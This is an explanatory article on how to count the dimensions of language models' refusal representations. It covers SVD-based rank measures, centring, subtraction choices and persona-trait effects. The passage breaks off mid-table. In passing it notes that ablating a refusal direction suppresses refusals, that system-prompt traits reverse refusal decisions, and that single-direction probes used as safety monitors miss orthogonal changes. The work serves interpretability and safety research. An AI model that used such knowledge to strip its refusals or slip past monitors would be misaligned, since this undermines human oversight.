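# How many dimensions a language model's refusal representation has, and how to test its rank

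## What does it mean to count the dimensions of a safety representation?

Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. The computation behind a refusal happens before the model writes its reply, in long lists of numbers that it produces while processing the request. These numbers differ systematically between requests the model will refuse and requests it will answer. The part that differs is a refusal representation or, more broadly, a safety representation. Counting its dimensions means determining whether the differences all lie along one line or spread over a plane or some larger subspace.

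Published papers disagree about how many dimensions refusal has. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, argued for one, while Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, describes a later shift towards subspaces with several dimensions. Some of the disagreement is about models and data, and some arises because "dimension" has several definitions in current use, which can give quite different numbers for the same measurements.

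### Activations and their differences

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes one vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An activation has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and 2,048 in the much smaller OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct. Each activation is therefore a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the term "direction" refers to a direction in that space.

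Even a request of twenty tokens produces hundreds of activations, so a researcher has to choose which ones to read. Studies of refusal commonly read them at the end of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole request but has not yet written anything. Chat models receive the user's text inside a template that marks where the user stops and the assistant begins, and *COSMIC* (2025) calls the tokens directly after the user's text "post-instruction tokens". For reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) averages activations over either the end-of-prompt tokens or the entire reasoning trace. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction at every layer and every post-instruction position, then kept the one that worked best on validation data. A claim about the dimensions of refusal is thus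 a claim about a particular layer and position, or about an average over several.

A single activation encodes much that is unrelated to refusal, such as the topic and language of the request. Subtracting one activation from another removes what they have in common. If a model's activation were (2, 5, 1) for a harmful request and (2, 1, 1) for a harmless one, the difference would be (0, 4, 0), which is nonzero only in the middle coordinate. The same method works for groups of requests, where the refusal direction is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones.

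That mean difference is a single vector by construction, so it cannot show how many dimensions refusal has. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gets more than one direction by computing a separate mean difference for each set of requests that call for non-compliance. A more general approach keeps the individual differences instead of averaging them. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, subtract one activation from the other in each pair of inputs and stack the differences as the rows of a matrix. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, does not pair inputs but subtracts the average harmless activation from each harmful one, so the rows average exactly to the refusal direction. Both methods produce a difference matrix M with n rows (one per request or pair) and d columns (one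 per coordinate of the activation).

### Singular value decomposition

The rank of M is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of one vector. In a matrix of rank 2, all rows lie in one plane through the origin. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the rank and also supplies a set of axes. It factors the matrix as

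M = UΣVᵀ

where the columns of U are orthogonal vectors of length one, the columns of V likewise, and Σ is a diagonal matrix that holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Written out for a single row i, this becomes

mᵢ = σ₁uᵢ₁v₁ + σ₂uᵢ₂v₂ + …

Each row is a difference between activations, so each right singular vector vₖ (a column of V) is a direction in activation space along which those differences extend. The number uᵢₖ gives the relative weight and sign of that direction in request i, and σₖ gives the direction's size over all requests together. The vector v₁ is the direction that maximises the sum of the rows' squared projections, and σ₁² equals that sum. Each later vector does the same among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. A component is one such direction together with its singular value. Some papers, such as *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*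 (Nakamura, 2026), store the differences as columns instead, so the left singular vectors are the directions in activation space.

The decomposition is useful for counting because the number of nonzero singular values equals the rank of M. The first k components also form the best rank-k approximation to M, as Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) explain in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*. "Best" means only that the error is smallest, and no step of the procedure involves refusal. The leading component may therefore be a refusal signal, an effect of the harmful prompts in a dataset happening to be longer than the harmless ones, or a mixture of the two.

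### Several counts from one matrix

Suppose a difference matrix has singular values 10, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their squares are 100, 16, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 122.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of nonzero singular values | 5 |
| Effective rank at 95% | 100/122 = 82.0%; 116/122 = 95.1% | 2 |
| Stable rank | 122/100 | 1.22 |
| Participation ratio | 122²/(10,000 + 256 + 16 + 1 + 1) | 1.45 |
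| Entropy-based effective rank | exponential of the entropy of 10/18, 4/18, 2/18, 1/18, 1/18 | 3.41 |

All five results are correct. They differ in how much weight they give to the small components.

The exact rank counts a tiny component the same as a huge one. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, call it ill-posed because a tiny change in the matrix can alter it. If the last singular value in the example fell from 1 to 0, the exact rank would drop from 5 to 4, but the stable rank would drop only from 1.22 to 1.21.

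The effective rank is the number of components needed to reach a stated share of the sum of squared singular values, here 95%. It is easy to interpret, but it depends on the threshold. In the example, two components barely reach 95%, while a threshold of 96% would require three and 80% would require one. Real matrices can be just as sensitive. Nakamura measured how the activations for 200 harmful requests changed between the base and safety-trained versions of three models, and needed 12 to 17 components to reach 95%. At a threshold of 80%, the count in the middle layers fell to 1 for two of the models and to about 1.2 for the other. Thibeault and colleagues, who list seven kinds of effective rank, set the threshold at 90%.

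"Effective rank" can refer to two different measures, so readers have to check which one a paper means. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) uses the term for the entropy-based measure in the last row of the table. That measure divides each singular value by the sum of them all and treats the results as probabilities. It responds to a long tail of small components, so it is 3.41 when the 95% count is 2.

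The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For any nonzero matrix, it lies between 1 and the exact rank. It measures how much the leading component dominates, so a value near 1 does not rule out other components. Ipsen and Saibaba give an example in which the singular values halve at each step (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). This matrix has full rank at any size, but its stable rank never exceeds 4/3.

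Unlike exact rank, stable rank can rise when a row is deleted, as Ipsen and Saibaba show. For example, if five requests have differences at right angles to one another, four of length 1 and one of length 10, the stable rank is 104/100 = 1.04. Without the long row, it is 4. One unusual request can therefore make a varied set look one-dimensional. Stable rank, again unlike exact rank, can also change when an invertible linear map is applied to the rows. Labunets proves that the map can multiply or divide it by up to the square of the map's condition number, which is the map's greatest stretch divided by its least. Comparing stable rank between layers therefore needs some care, because their coordinates may have quite different scales.

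The participation ratio is the square of the summed squared singular values, divided by the sum of their fourth powers. When D singular values are equal and the rest are zero, it equals D. It is never smaller than the stable rank, because it accounts for how the remaining components compare with one another and not only with the largest. Many papers define it through the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix; *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) gives both versions. The two agree for a centred matrix, because each eigenvalue is a squared singular value divided by the number of rows, and that divisor cancels. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that a number of components equal to the participation ratio typically covers 70 to 80% of the variance, so the participation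 ratio will usually be lower than an effective rank at 95%.

### Centring and the number of rows

Before any of these calculations, a researcher must decide whether to centre the matrix, that is, to subtract the average row from every row. For example, the four differences (11, 1), (11, −1), (9, 1) and (9, −1) all point mainly to the right. Without centring, the squared singular values are 404 and 4, so one component accounts for 99% of the total, and the stable rank is 1.01. Subtracting the average row, (10, 0), leaves (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the corners of a square. The squared singular values are then 4 and 4, and both the effective rank and the stable rank are 2.

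The uncentred count includes the shift that all four requests share, while the centred count describes only how they vary around it, so neither is the one true count. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures the variety of language-model output, makes the same distinction for text embeddings and reports that the mean direction dominates the uncentred values. In Nakamura's matrices, centring raised the effective rank from 12–17 components to 76–80.

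In the matrix that Labunets uses, the average row is the refusal direction, so centring the matrix subtracts the vector that the single-direction account describes. A low uncentred rank may therefore reflect little more than a large average shift shared by harmful requests, and a high centred rank is compatible with only that shift affecting behaviour. Labunets keeps both parts, defining the refusal subspace as the mean difference plus the directions spanned by the centred rows. It can be unclear from a method's name whether the matrix was centred. Wang and colleagues point out that principal component analysis centres the matrix first, whereas SVD can be applied with or without that step.

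The number of requests limits all these counts. A matrix with n rows has rank at most n, however many coordinates an activation has. Centring lowers the limit to n − 1 because the rows then sum to zero, so each row is minus the sum of the others. With two requests, the centred rows are exact opposites and lie on a single line. Sixty requests to a model with 2,048-dimensional activations can reveal at most 60 dimensions, or 59 after centring. Because measured activations are almost never exactly linearly dependent, the exact rank nearly always equals this limit, in which case it reflects only the number of prompts the researcher used.

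Labunets found stable ranks of about 1 to 3 with 60 requests. These are far below the ceiling set by the number of requests, so having too few requests does not explain the low ranks. The shared mean probably explains part of the result, because the matrices were uncentred. Nakamura checked the same issue by varying the number of requests. At a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the uncentred effective rank was 9 with 50 requests, 16 with 100 and 17 with 200. This suggests that, for this measure, 50 requests were too few and 200 were close to enough.

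Small samples also distort counts that stay well under the ceiling. For large centred matrices with rows and columns of even size, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

1/(measured participation ratio) ≈ 1/(rows) + 1/(columns) + 1/(true participation ratio)

If the true dimension were 50 and activations had 4,096 coordinates, the measured dimension would be about 27 with 60 requests and about 40 with 200. Two studies of the same model could therefore report different dimensions just because one used more requests. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimator, which averages only over products of distinct rows and columns. Noise also produces its own singular values, a separate problem that requires a threshold or a test.

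### Describing, predicting and changing refusal

All the measures so far measure what may be called descriptive rank, the number of components needed to describe the differences. Predictive rank is the number needed to predict whether the model refuses. Causal rank is the number a researcher must intervene on to change whether the model refuses. These three ranks need not agree, and an invented case shows how they can differ.

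Suppose a model's activations vary along four directions, which encode the language of the request, its length, whether its subject is dangerous, and whether it asks for instructions. The model refuses only if the subject is dangerous and the request asks for instructions, so it will answer a question about the history of nerve gas. SVD of the centred activations returns the four directions as components, with singular values 6, 5, 4 and 3 in that order.

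The descriptive rank at 95% is 4, because the three largest components account for only 77 of the 86 units of squared size. The predictive rank is 2, since language and length are irrelevant and the subject alone would wrongly predict a refusal of the history question. A classifier can add the two useful readings together and so use a single direction, but it needs both components to build that direction. The causal rank is 1 if the aim is to stop refusals, because ablating the subject component (setting the activation's part along that direction to zero) removes a condition that every refusal requires.

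Even in the invented model, the causal count depends on the aim and on what is counted. Making the model refuse a harmless request that has neither property requires adding both, which involves two components, but a single vector, the sum of the two shifts, adds both at once. Wang and colleagues count the dimensions of the subspace used for the intervention, whether or not its directions coincide with single components. Their "steering dimensionality" is the smallest number of dimensions needed both to induce a behaviour and to suppress it, with little further gain from adding more. By that standard the invented model would score 1, because adding the combined vector induces refusal, and ablating its direction removes both properties from a request that has them.

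The case also shows that a component's size is a poor guide to its importance, since the two largest components are unrelated to refusal. Nakamura reports a real example in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where removing only the second-largest component barely changed how often the model refused.

Predictive rank, like descriptive rank, can be a matter of degree. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial on predicting the activity of one group of neurons from another, describes a ten-dimensional predictive subspace whose effective dimension is close to two, because the other eight dimensions contribute so little. To account for this, the tutorial computes the participation ratio over the predictable variance only.

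These numbers matter in practice largely because of monitoring. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes went from a diagnostic technique to active safety monitors. Probes take little compute to run, but *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) notes that they generalise poorly, and cites evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. A linear probe with a single output measures activations along one direction, so changes at right angles to that direction don't affect its output. In the invented model, a probe on the subject component would give the same score to the history question and to a request for a nerve gas recipe.

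## Which activations should be subtracted from which?

A difference matrix contains every difference between the activations being compared, including differences unrelated to refusal, so the meaning of its components depends on which activations a researcher subtracts. Studies of refusal mostly compare harmful requests with harmless ones, two forms of the same request, or a safety-trained model with its base model. In the formulas below, h(x) is the activation on request x at a fixed layer and token position.

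### Harmful minus harmless requests

The refusal direction comes from a contrast within one model. For a harmful request xᵢ, the row of the difference matrix is

mᵢ = h(xᵢ) − average of h over the harmless requests

This subtraction removes what the harmful and harmless requests share on average, such as the effect of a common chat template. It keeps every average difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to refusal, and the variation among the harmful requests, which cover many topics.

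The harmful and harmless requests often come from different datasets. For *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues drew 128 training requests from four collections of harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. Requests from such sources differ in wording as well as harmfulness.

The differences in wording can be large. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on activations from several datasets, including Alpaca and three of the four harmful collections. These classifiers were over 98% accurate on new requests from the same datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short word sequences was usually over 95% accurate too. The team then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so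 that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The activation classifiers labelled only 8 to 37% of these altered requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the requests, accuracy on two of the datasets recovered to between 83 and 100%.

The experiment suggests that the classifiers relied heavily on how the harmful requests were phrased. A mean difference between the same datasets would also include the difference in phrasing. The experiment does not show how much of a difference matrix comes from phrasing, because a classifier can rely on a small feature that separates the datasets well.

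One remedy is to match the requests in advance. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares political requests that involve organising other people with requests that involve acting alone, using 108 pairs with no average difference in word count. A difference of half a character remained, which was statistically significant because it hardly varied between pairs, so the paper judges balance by the size of a difference rather than its significance. Texts matched on some properties can still differ on others. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), one set of safe texts had the same topics and register as the harmful texts but only about half as many words.

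Another problem is that "harmful" describes the request, not whether the model refuses it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead subtracts the average activation on prompts the model answered from the average on prompts it refused. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, kept only unsafe requests that the model refused and safe requests that it answered. Their filter removes unsafe requests that the model answered and safe requests that it refused, but a researcher would need those to distinguish harmfulness from refusal.

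The result also depends on which refusals a study includes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* covers eleven categories and finds a different direction for each. It also finds that refusals based on safety or content policy resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of requests that are underspecified or beyond the model's abilities. A matrix that pools several categories may therefore need more components than one built from a single category.

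### One request in two forms

To keep the topic constant, a researcher can compare two variants of the same request:

mᵢ = h(xᵢ in form A) − h(xᵢ in form B)

The two forms might be the same question in two languages, or with and without a system prompt. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of the topic's effect but leaves the effect of the form itself. If form A adds a fifty-word system prompt, the row includes the effect those fifty words have on any request, harmful or not.

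D'Incà and colleagues found such an effect in models that accept images as well as text. In Gemma 3, both safe and unsafe images produced activations that pointed strongly along the refusal direction computed from text. To estimate what images have in common, the team averaged the activations for randomly coloured images, then subtracted this average from every image activation. Unsafe images then fell on the refusal side and safe images on the other side. A cosine-based measure of separation also rose in two other models. Subtracting a fixed vector moves the zero point, which had been far from the boundary between the safe and unsafe activations, without changing the distance between them.

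It is also possible to keep the request and vary the reply:

mᵢ = h(xᵢ followed by a refusal) − h(xᵢ followed by a compliant answer)

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses this contrast with the same refusal text for every request, so the style of refusal does not vary. The paper acknowledges that the direction may describe that particular text and miss the variety of natural refusals. The activations also come from the end of the reply, so they record the effect of reading a refusal that the researchers wrote, which may differ from the computation that leads a model to refuse.

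### The safety-trained model minus its base model

The remaining contrast keeps the request and changes the model:

mᵢ = h_trained(xᵢ) − h_base(xᵢ)

This subtraction is meaningful because the chat model's training starts from the base model's weights, so the coordinates of the two activations roughly correspond. Topic and length affect both activations, but their effects cancel only to the extent that the two models encode them in the same way. The difference also includes everything else that training changed, and developers usually train a chat model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and keep to a certain tone as well as to refuse.

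*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applies SVD to differences of this type for several datasets, then compares the leading components between datasets. It treats components that point in opposite directions as evidence about how training affects alignment. But SVD determines each component only up to its sign, because v and −v fit the data equally well. Without a rule for choosing signs, only the absolute value of the cosine between two components is meaningful.

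A narrower comparison is possible if the starting model can already chat, because both versions then follow general instructions. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further to refuse jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and compared the model before and after. They point out that this comparison can miss relevant features the model already had, such as recognising toxic content, because the training may not need to change them.

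Pan and colleagues do not apply SVD to the rows directly. They fit a linear map from the old activations to the new ones,

h_after ≈ W·h_before + b

and decompose W − I, where I is the identity matrix. The fitted change for a request is (W − I)·h_before + b. Since b is the same for every request and does not enter the decomposition, a uniform shift adds nothing to the rank. In this respect the method resembles centring, so its effective ranks are not comparable with those of an uncentred difference matrix.

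### Four matrices from the same prompts

*An Effective-Rank Audit of Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts* (Nakamura, 2026) measured how much the choice of subtraction matters. It compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 200 harmful requests, on topics such as cybercrime, weapons and fraud, and 200 harmless factual questions as controls. All activations come from the last token of the prompt.

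The main complication is the chat template, because base models normally receive plain text without it. If each model gets its usual input, the difference between their activations reflects both the change of model and the change of text. Nakamura computes four matrices to separate these effects. The results below are for Llama, averaged over layers. The ranks are effective ranks at 95% for the harmful requests, converted from Nakamura's fractions of 4,096 dimensions. The last column gives the absolute cosine between the leading component and the refusal direction in the trained model, where 1 means they lie on the same line and 0 means they are perpendicular.

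| Matrix | Row for request xᵢ | Effective rank | Cosine with refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | h_trained(xᵢ in template) − h_base(xᵢ as plain text) | 46 | 0.32 |
| Template-matched | h_trained(xᵢ in template) − h_base(xᵢ in template) | 12 | 0.34 |
| Within-aligned | h_trained(xᵢ in template) − h_trained(xᵢ as plain text) | 54 | not given |
| Difference-in-differences | template-matched row − average template-matched row for the controls | 41 | 0.77 |

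The naive matrix mixes the effect of training with the effect of the template. Nakamura attributes this choice to Arditi and colleagues, but they compared harmful and harmless requests within a single chat model and did not use a base model.

**Template-matched subtraction** gives both models the template. In Llama, this cut the measured effective rank from 46 to 12, probably because Nakamura reads the activations at the last token. In the template, that token is always the same marker, but in plain text it is the end of the request, which can vary between requests. The naive subtraction therefore adds variation between rows that comes from how each request ends.

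In the **within-aligned** matrix, both activations come from the trained model and only the template changes, so the matrix isolates the template's effect on that model. One table in the audit labels it "alignment-stage shift only", which does not fit because the definition involves no base model. Its rank of 54 supports the explanation above, since this matrix also subtracts plain-text activations from templated ones.

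Even when the template is matched, the two models may respond differently to its markers whatever the request, because a base model has had little or no training on them. A difference-in-differences removes this effect by subtracting the average row for the control questions, which show the same effect without the harmful content. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* applies the same logic to behaviour. When the prompt asked a model to imitate harmful texts about sports, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 1.6% to 53.9%. The rate stayed at zero when the model imitated safe texts, so 52.3 percentage points were specific to the harmful ones.

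The template-matched ranks were 12 for Llama, 17 for Gemma and 16 for Qwen, compared with about 24, 34 and 18 for the control questions. Nakamura concludes that the change on safety-relevant requests is about twice as concentrated as the general effect of training. This holds for Llama and Gemma but hardly for Qwen. The harmful requests may also be more alike in style than the factual questions, which would lower their rank for reasons unrelated to safety. A comparison with ordinary concepts, such as English versus French, also found low ranks.

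### Why the rank and the direction need different subtractions

Matching the template changed Llama's rank a lot but barely changed the direction. The cosine with the refusal direction rose from 0.32 to 0.34 in Llama and from 0.37 to 0.39 in Gemma. Subtracting the control average raised the cosine to 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen (from 0.18), but it also raised Llama's rank from 12 to 41.

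Both effects follow from how SVD treats a constant shift. Suppose that every template-matched row for a harmful request is the sum of

- a general training shift g, with squared length 180, which control requests share
- a refusal-specific shift r at right angles to it, with squared length 10
- scatter that differs between requests, with an average squared size of 10 spread equally over 20 further directions

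The average row, g + r, accounts for 190 of the 200 units of squared size, or exactly 95%, so the effective rank is 1. However, the leading component represents refusal poorly because it is mostly g. Its cosine with r is √(10/190), or about 0.23.

Subtracting the control average removes g. The leading component is now r, with a cosine of 1, but it accounts for only 10 of the remaining 20 units. Reaching 95% of the total also requires 18 of the scatter directions, so the effective rank is 19. The amount of scatter is unchanged, but it is now a larger share of a smaller total.

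Nakamura's template-matched matrices have the same structure as the example before subtraction. The cosine between the leading component and the average row was above 0.999 in Llama and Gemma, so that component is in effect the average change from training. Matching the template lowers the measured rank by removing variation between rows. Recovering the refusal direction requires removing a constant shift, which raises the measured rank, so no single subtraction can be expected to give both the lowest rank and the right direction.

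A short derivation shows what the control subtraction recovers. Averaging the difference-in-differences rows and rearranging the terms gives

average row = (harmful − control average in the trained model) − (harmful − control average in the base model)

The first bracket is the refusal direction. The second is the same contrast in the base model, which can distinguish a request about weapons from a question about geography without refusal training. The average row therefore equals the refusal direction only if the base model's contrast is zero, and points the same way only if that contrast lies along the same line. This may partly explain why the cosines are below 1.

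Qwen had the lowest average cosine, although it reached 0.80 at the best layer. Nakamura considers the low average consistent with a more distributed safety mechanism in Qwen. The average would also be low if Qwen's base model had a larger contrast that pointed in a different direction, and the cosine alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. It also doesn't show whether removing a component would change refusal, which Nakamura tests separately by ablation.

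### Centring and the count near 78

Centring raised Nakamura's ranks for the same reason, since it removes the whole average row. The template-matched ranks rose to 77.6 for Llama, 76.2 for Gemma and 80.4 for Qwen. Centring the difference-in-differences matrix would give exactly the same values, because the two matrices differ only by the same vector in every row, which centring removes. For Llama, the same scatter therefore gives an effective rank of 12 with the full average in place, 41 without the part shared with the controls, and 78 with no average.

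Nakamura's audit describes the centred result as consistent with other work that finds several refusal directions, but it does not claim that safety has 78 dimensions. The scatter includes any difference in how the two models encode the topic, wording or length of a request, so some of it may have nothing to do with refusal.

The count may also depend on the number of prompts. Centring 200 rows leaves at most 199 components. If these were all equal, reaching 95% would take 190 of them, so a count of 78 means the scatter is far from uniform. The count could still rise with more prompts, because new requests can bring in new topics and phrasings that add to the long tail of small components.

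Nakamura's check on sample size covers only the uncentred matrix, so it doesn't show whether the centred count levels off as prompts are added. The uncentred effective rank in a middle layer of Gemma was 12 with 50 prompts, 22 with 100 and 24 with 200, and Llama's levelled off similarly. But the leading component covers roughly 80% or more of the total in the middle layers, so the uncentred count can reach 95% by including only part of the scatter. The centred count must cover 95% of the scatter itself, which includes much more of the tail.

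In a second check in the audit, Nakamura repeatedly drew 200 prompts at random with replacement, so that each draw contained only about 126 different prompts, and recomputed the uncentred rank. The average rank hardly changed at a Qwen layer with a rank of 5, but it fell from 19 to 15.4 at a Llama layer and from 49 to 35.9 at another Qwen layer. Higher counts fell more, so a count of 78 would probably fall further still, which suggests that 200 prompts are too few to determine it. Repeating the centred calculation with 100, 200 and 400 prompts would test this directly.

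### What a study has to report

A rank is hard to interpret, and harder to compare with another study's, unless you know how the activations were paired and centred, and which template, layer and token position were used.

Researchers should report which activations they subtracted from which, where the requests came from, and whether they matched the requests for length, topic and phrasing. They should also report whether they sorted the requests by harmfulness or by how the model responded.

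Researchers should report the template used on each side of the subtraction, because it can change the model's behaviour as well as its activations. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), removing the template tokens that follow the request lowered Llama-2-Chat-7B's refusal rate from 100% to 85.3%.

In the same paper, activations at the last token of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token clustered by whether the model refused. The same subtraction could therefore measure mainly harmfulness at one position and mainly refusal a few tokens later, so "the end of the prompt" is too vague to identify the position. The best position may also differ between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses activations from the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but from the fifth-to-last in Llama-3.1-8B.

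Averaging ranks over layers can hide large differences between them. Nakamura's figure of 16 for Qwen is an average that includes ranks of 5 at layer 13, 19 at layer 18 and 49 at layer 24. For the same model and prompts, measuring only layer 24 would give a rank about ten times as high as measuring only layer 13.

Researchers should report which vector they subtracted, because subtracting a control average removes something different from subtracting the matrix's own average. They should also give the number of prompts alongside the result, especially for a centred matrix, whose dimension count depends most on small components.

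## How do variants of the same request move a model's activations?

Comparing two forms of a request gives one difference in activations per request. Many studies use more than two forms, such as the same request under a dozen system prompts, so each request has several differences. Researchers often average these over requests before applying SVD, and the averages can have far fewer components than the individual differences.

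### Requests by variants

The activations from such a study form a grid, with a row for each of n requests and a column for each form of the request. One column holds the reference form, for example the request with no system prompt, and the other m columns hold the variants. If hᵢⱼ is the activation for request i in variant j, and hᵢ₀ is the activation for the same request in its reference form, the shift is

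dᵢⱼ = hᵢⱼ − hᵢ₀

There are n × m shifts, and a researcher can turn them into a difference matrix in several ways.

| Rows | Number of rows | What the components describe |
|---|---|---|
| Every shift | n × m | How individual requests shift under all the variants |
| All shifts for one variant | n | How requests differ in their response to that variant |
| The average shift for each variant | m | The average effects of the variants |

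The grid also lets a researcher hold out requests, variants or both when testing a rank.

Each shift is the sum of an average for its variant and a departure specific to the request:

dᵢⱼ = bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

Here bⱼ is the average shift for variant j, and the departures cᵢⱼ, which statisticians call the interaction between request and variant, sum to zero over the requests. Averaging over requests keeps bⱼ and discards cᵢⱼ, so SVD gives the rank of the average shifts, which may differ from the rank of the individual shifts.

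Suppose a variant shifts four requests by (3, 4), (3, 4), (3, −4) and (3, −4). The changes in the second coordinate cancel, so the average shift is (3, 0), which has rank 1. Yet the second coordinate accounts for most of the total squared size of the individual shifts (64 of 100). If that coordinate determined refusal, the variant would make the model more likely to refuse two of the requests and less likely to refuse the other two.

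If the departures are independent noise, averaging over 1,000 requests divides their squared size by 1,000 and gives a precise estimate of each variant's typical effect. But the departures may also include systematic responses to what a request is about, which researchers cannot detect from the averages alone. It would help if they reported what share of the individual shifts' squared size the averages account for. If that share were a tenth, four components that account for 78% of the averages' squared size would account for only about 8% of the individual shifts' squared size, plus any part of the departures that lay along the same directions.

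### Traits in the system prompt

Cao (2026), in *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, examined how a character description in the system prompt affects refusal in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B. The study used 15 traits in three families of five: adversarial roles such as an edgy hacker, benign roles such as a paediatrician, and personality traits such as being extremely agreeable. Cao estimated the components from four traits in each family and kept the fifth for testing.

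The activations come from the last prompt token, at the layer where harmful and benign requests were furthest apart relative to the typical size of an activation. For each of 12 traits, Cao averaged the shift over 1,000 harmful prompts, which reduced 12,000 shifts to a matrix with 12 rows. After the average row was subtracted from each row, the first four components accounted for 78%, 79% and 77% of the variance (the total squared size of what remained) in the three models.

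The matrix has twelve centred rows, so its rank is at most 11. If all 11 components were equal, the first four would hold 4/11, or 36%, of the total. The measured shares are about twice that, so the average shifts are clearly concentrated.

The figures probably refer to 12 traits. The section that reports them gives no count, but Cao's experimental details describe a 12-row matrix and put the share of its first four components at roughly 80%. If the figures covered all 15 traits, the rank could be as high as 14 and equal components would put 29% in the first four, but the conclusion would be the same.

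The effective rank at the 95% threshold, however, would be between 5 and 10, because the first four components leave 21 to 23% of the variance unexplained. That remainder lies in at most seven further components, none larger than the fourth, and the exact rank depends on how evenly they share it.

The choice of traits also favours a low rank. The averages of three families can differ in only two independent directions, and Cao notes that traits from the same family tend to produce similar shifts. Suppose the differences between families accounted for 72% of the variance and the rest was spread evenly over the nine dimensions within families. The first two components would then hold 72%, and the next two would add two-ninths of the remaining 28%, for a total of about 78%. A library with ten families might well need more components.

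Persona studies have used the same procedure, averaging and then decomposing, on many more rows. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied PCA to between 377 and 463 role vectors per model and needed 4 to 19 components to explain 70% of the variance. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) gives the counts by model as 4 for Gemma, 8 for Qwen 3 32B and 19 for Llama 3.3 70B. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), the first two components of 385 trait directions explained 59% of the variance and the third explained less than 10%. None of these studies measured refusal, but they suggest that averaged persona vectors commonly have low rank and that the number of components varies a lot between models. Cao's twelve traits are too few to show whether those models would need 4 components or 19 for a wider set.

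*The Assistant Axis* also compared its components with activations from 18,777 ordinary chat responses. The components explained only 19.4 to 33.6% of the variance in these activations, and the paper attributes the rest to the content and syntax of the responses. This shows that a few components can describe averages well but individual activations poorly. It doesn't measure the interaction directly, because the responses were to different requests.

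### What the trait components leave out

Cao defines each shift relative to the model without a trait. That reference is the same in every row, so centring removes it, and the components describe only how the traits differ from one another. Cao found that most traits moved harmful requests towards the benign end of the refusal direction. The components can include differences in how far the traits moved these requests, but not the average movement.

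Cao averages only over harmful requests, so the rows also include each system prompt's effect on any request. Subtracting the same trait's average shift on benign requests would remove this general effect, as the control questions did in Nakamura's audit.

The behavioural results suggest that the discarded interaction is substantial. Cao reports how much each trait changes the refusal rate and how many individual decisions it reverses. If all the reversals for a trait went in one direction, the two numbers would be equal. On harmful requests, the traits reversed an average of 12.4% of Llama's decisions but changed its refusal rate by only 6.4 percentage points, so about half of the reversals cancelled out. About half also cancelled out in Qwen, and 30% in Gemma. Some reversals may be due to random variation between generated answers, and repeated runs without a trait would show how many.

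The effect of a trait can depend strongly on the request. Without a trait, Llama refused to write an article supporting a false account of the Korean War, but it answered a question about how a researcher could access classified documents, which can be answered safely by describing lawful routes. Five of the 12 traits, including boldness and empathy, reversed both decisions, which a uniform shift towards or away from refusal could not do. The document request is benign, so it would not enter Cao's averages.

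### Varying the number of trait components

Cao also tested the components by training a small set of added weights to make the model's activations under a trait match its activations without one. The training penalises differences only along the first k components. For Llama, Cao tried k = 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 11.

Refusal of harmful requests generally rose with k, but the gains shrank beyond moderate values. At every k, the traits changed the refusal rate far less than they did in the untrained model, and this effect varied only mildly with k. Even one component produced much of the stability, so the sweep gives little reason to single out four. Cao chose four as a compromise between covering most of the variance and keeping the constraint narrow.

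With k = 4, the benefit extended to the held-out traits, which were a survivalist, a museum guide and a curious personality. The table shows the average change in the refusal rate on harmful requests, in percentage points, before and after training.

| Model | 12 traits used in training | 3 held-out traits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.4 → 2.6 | 7.1 → 2.8 |
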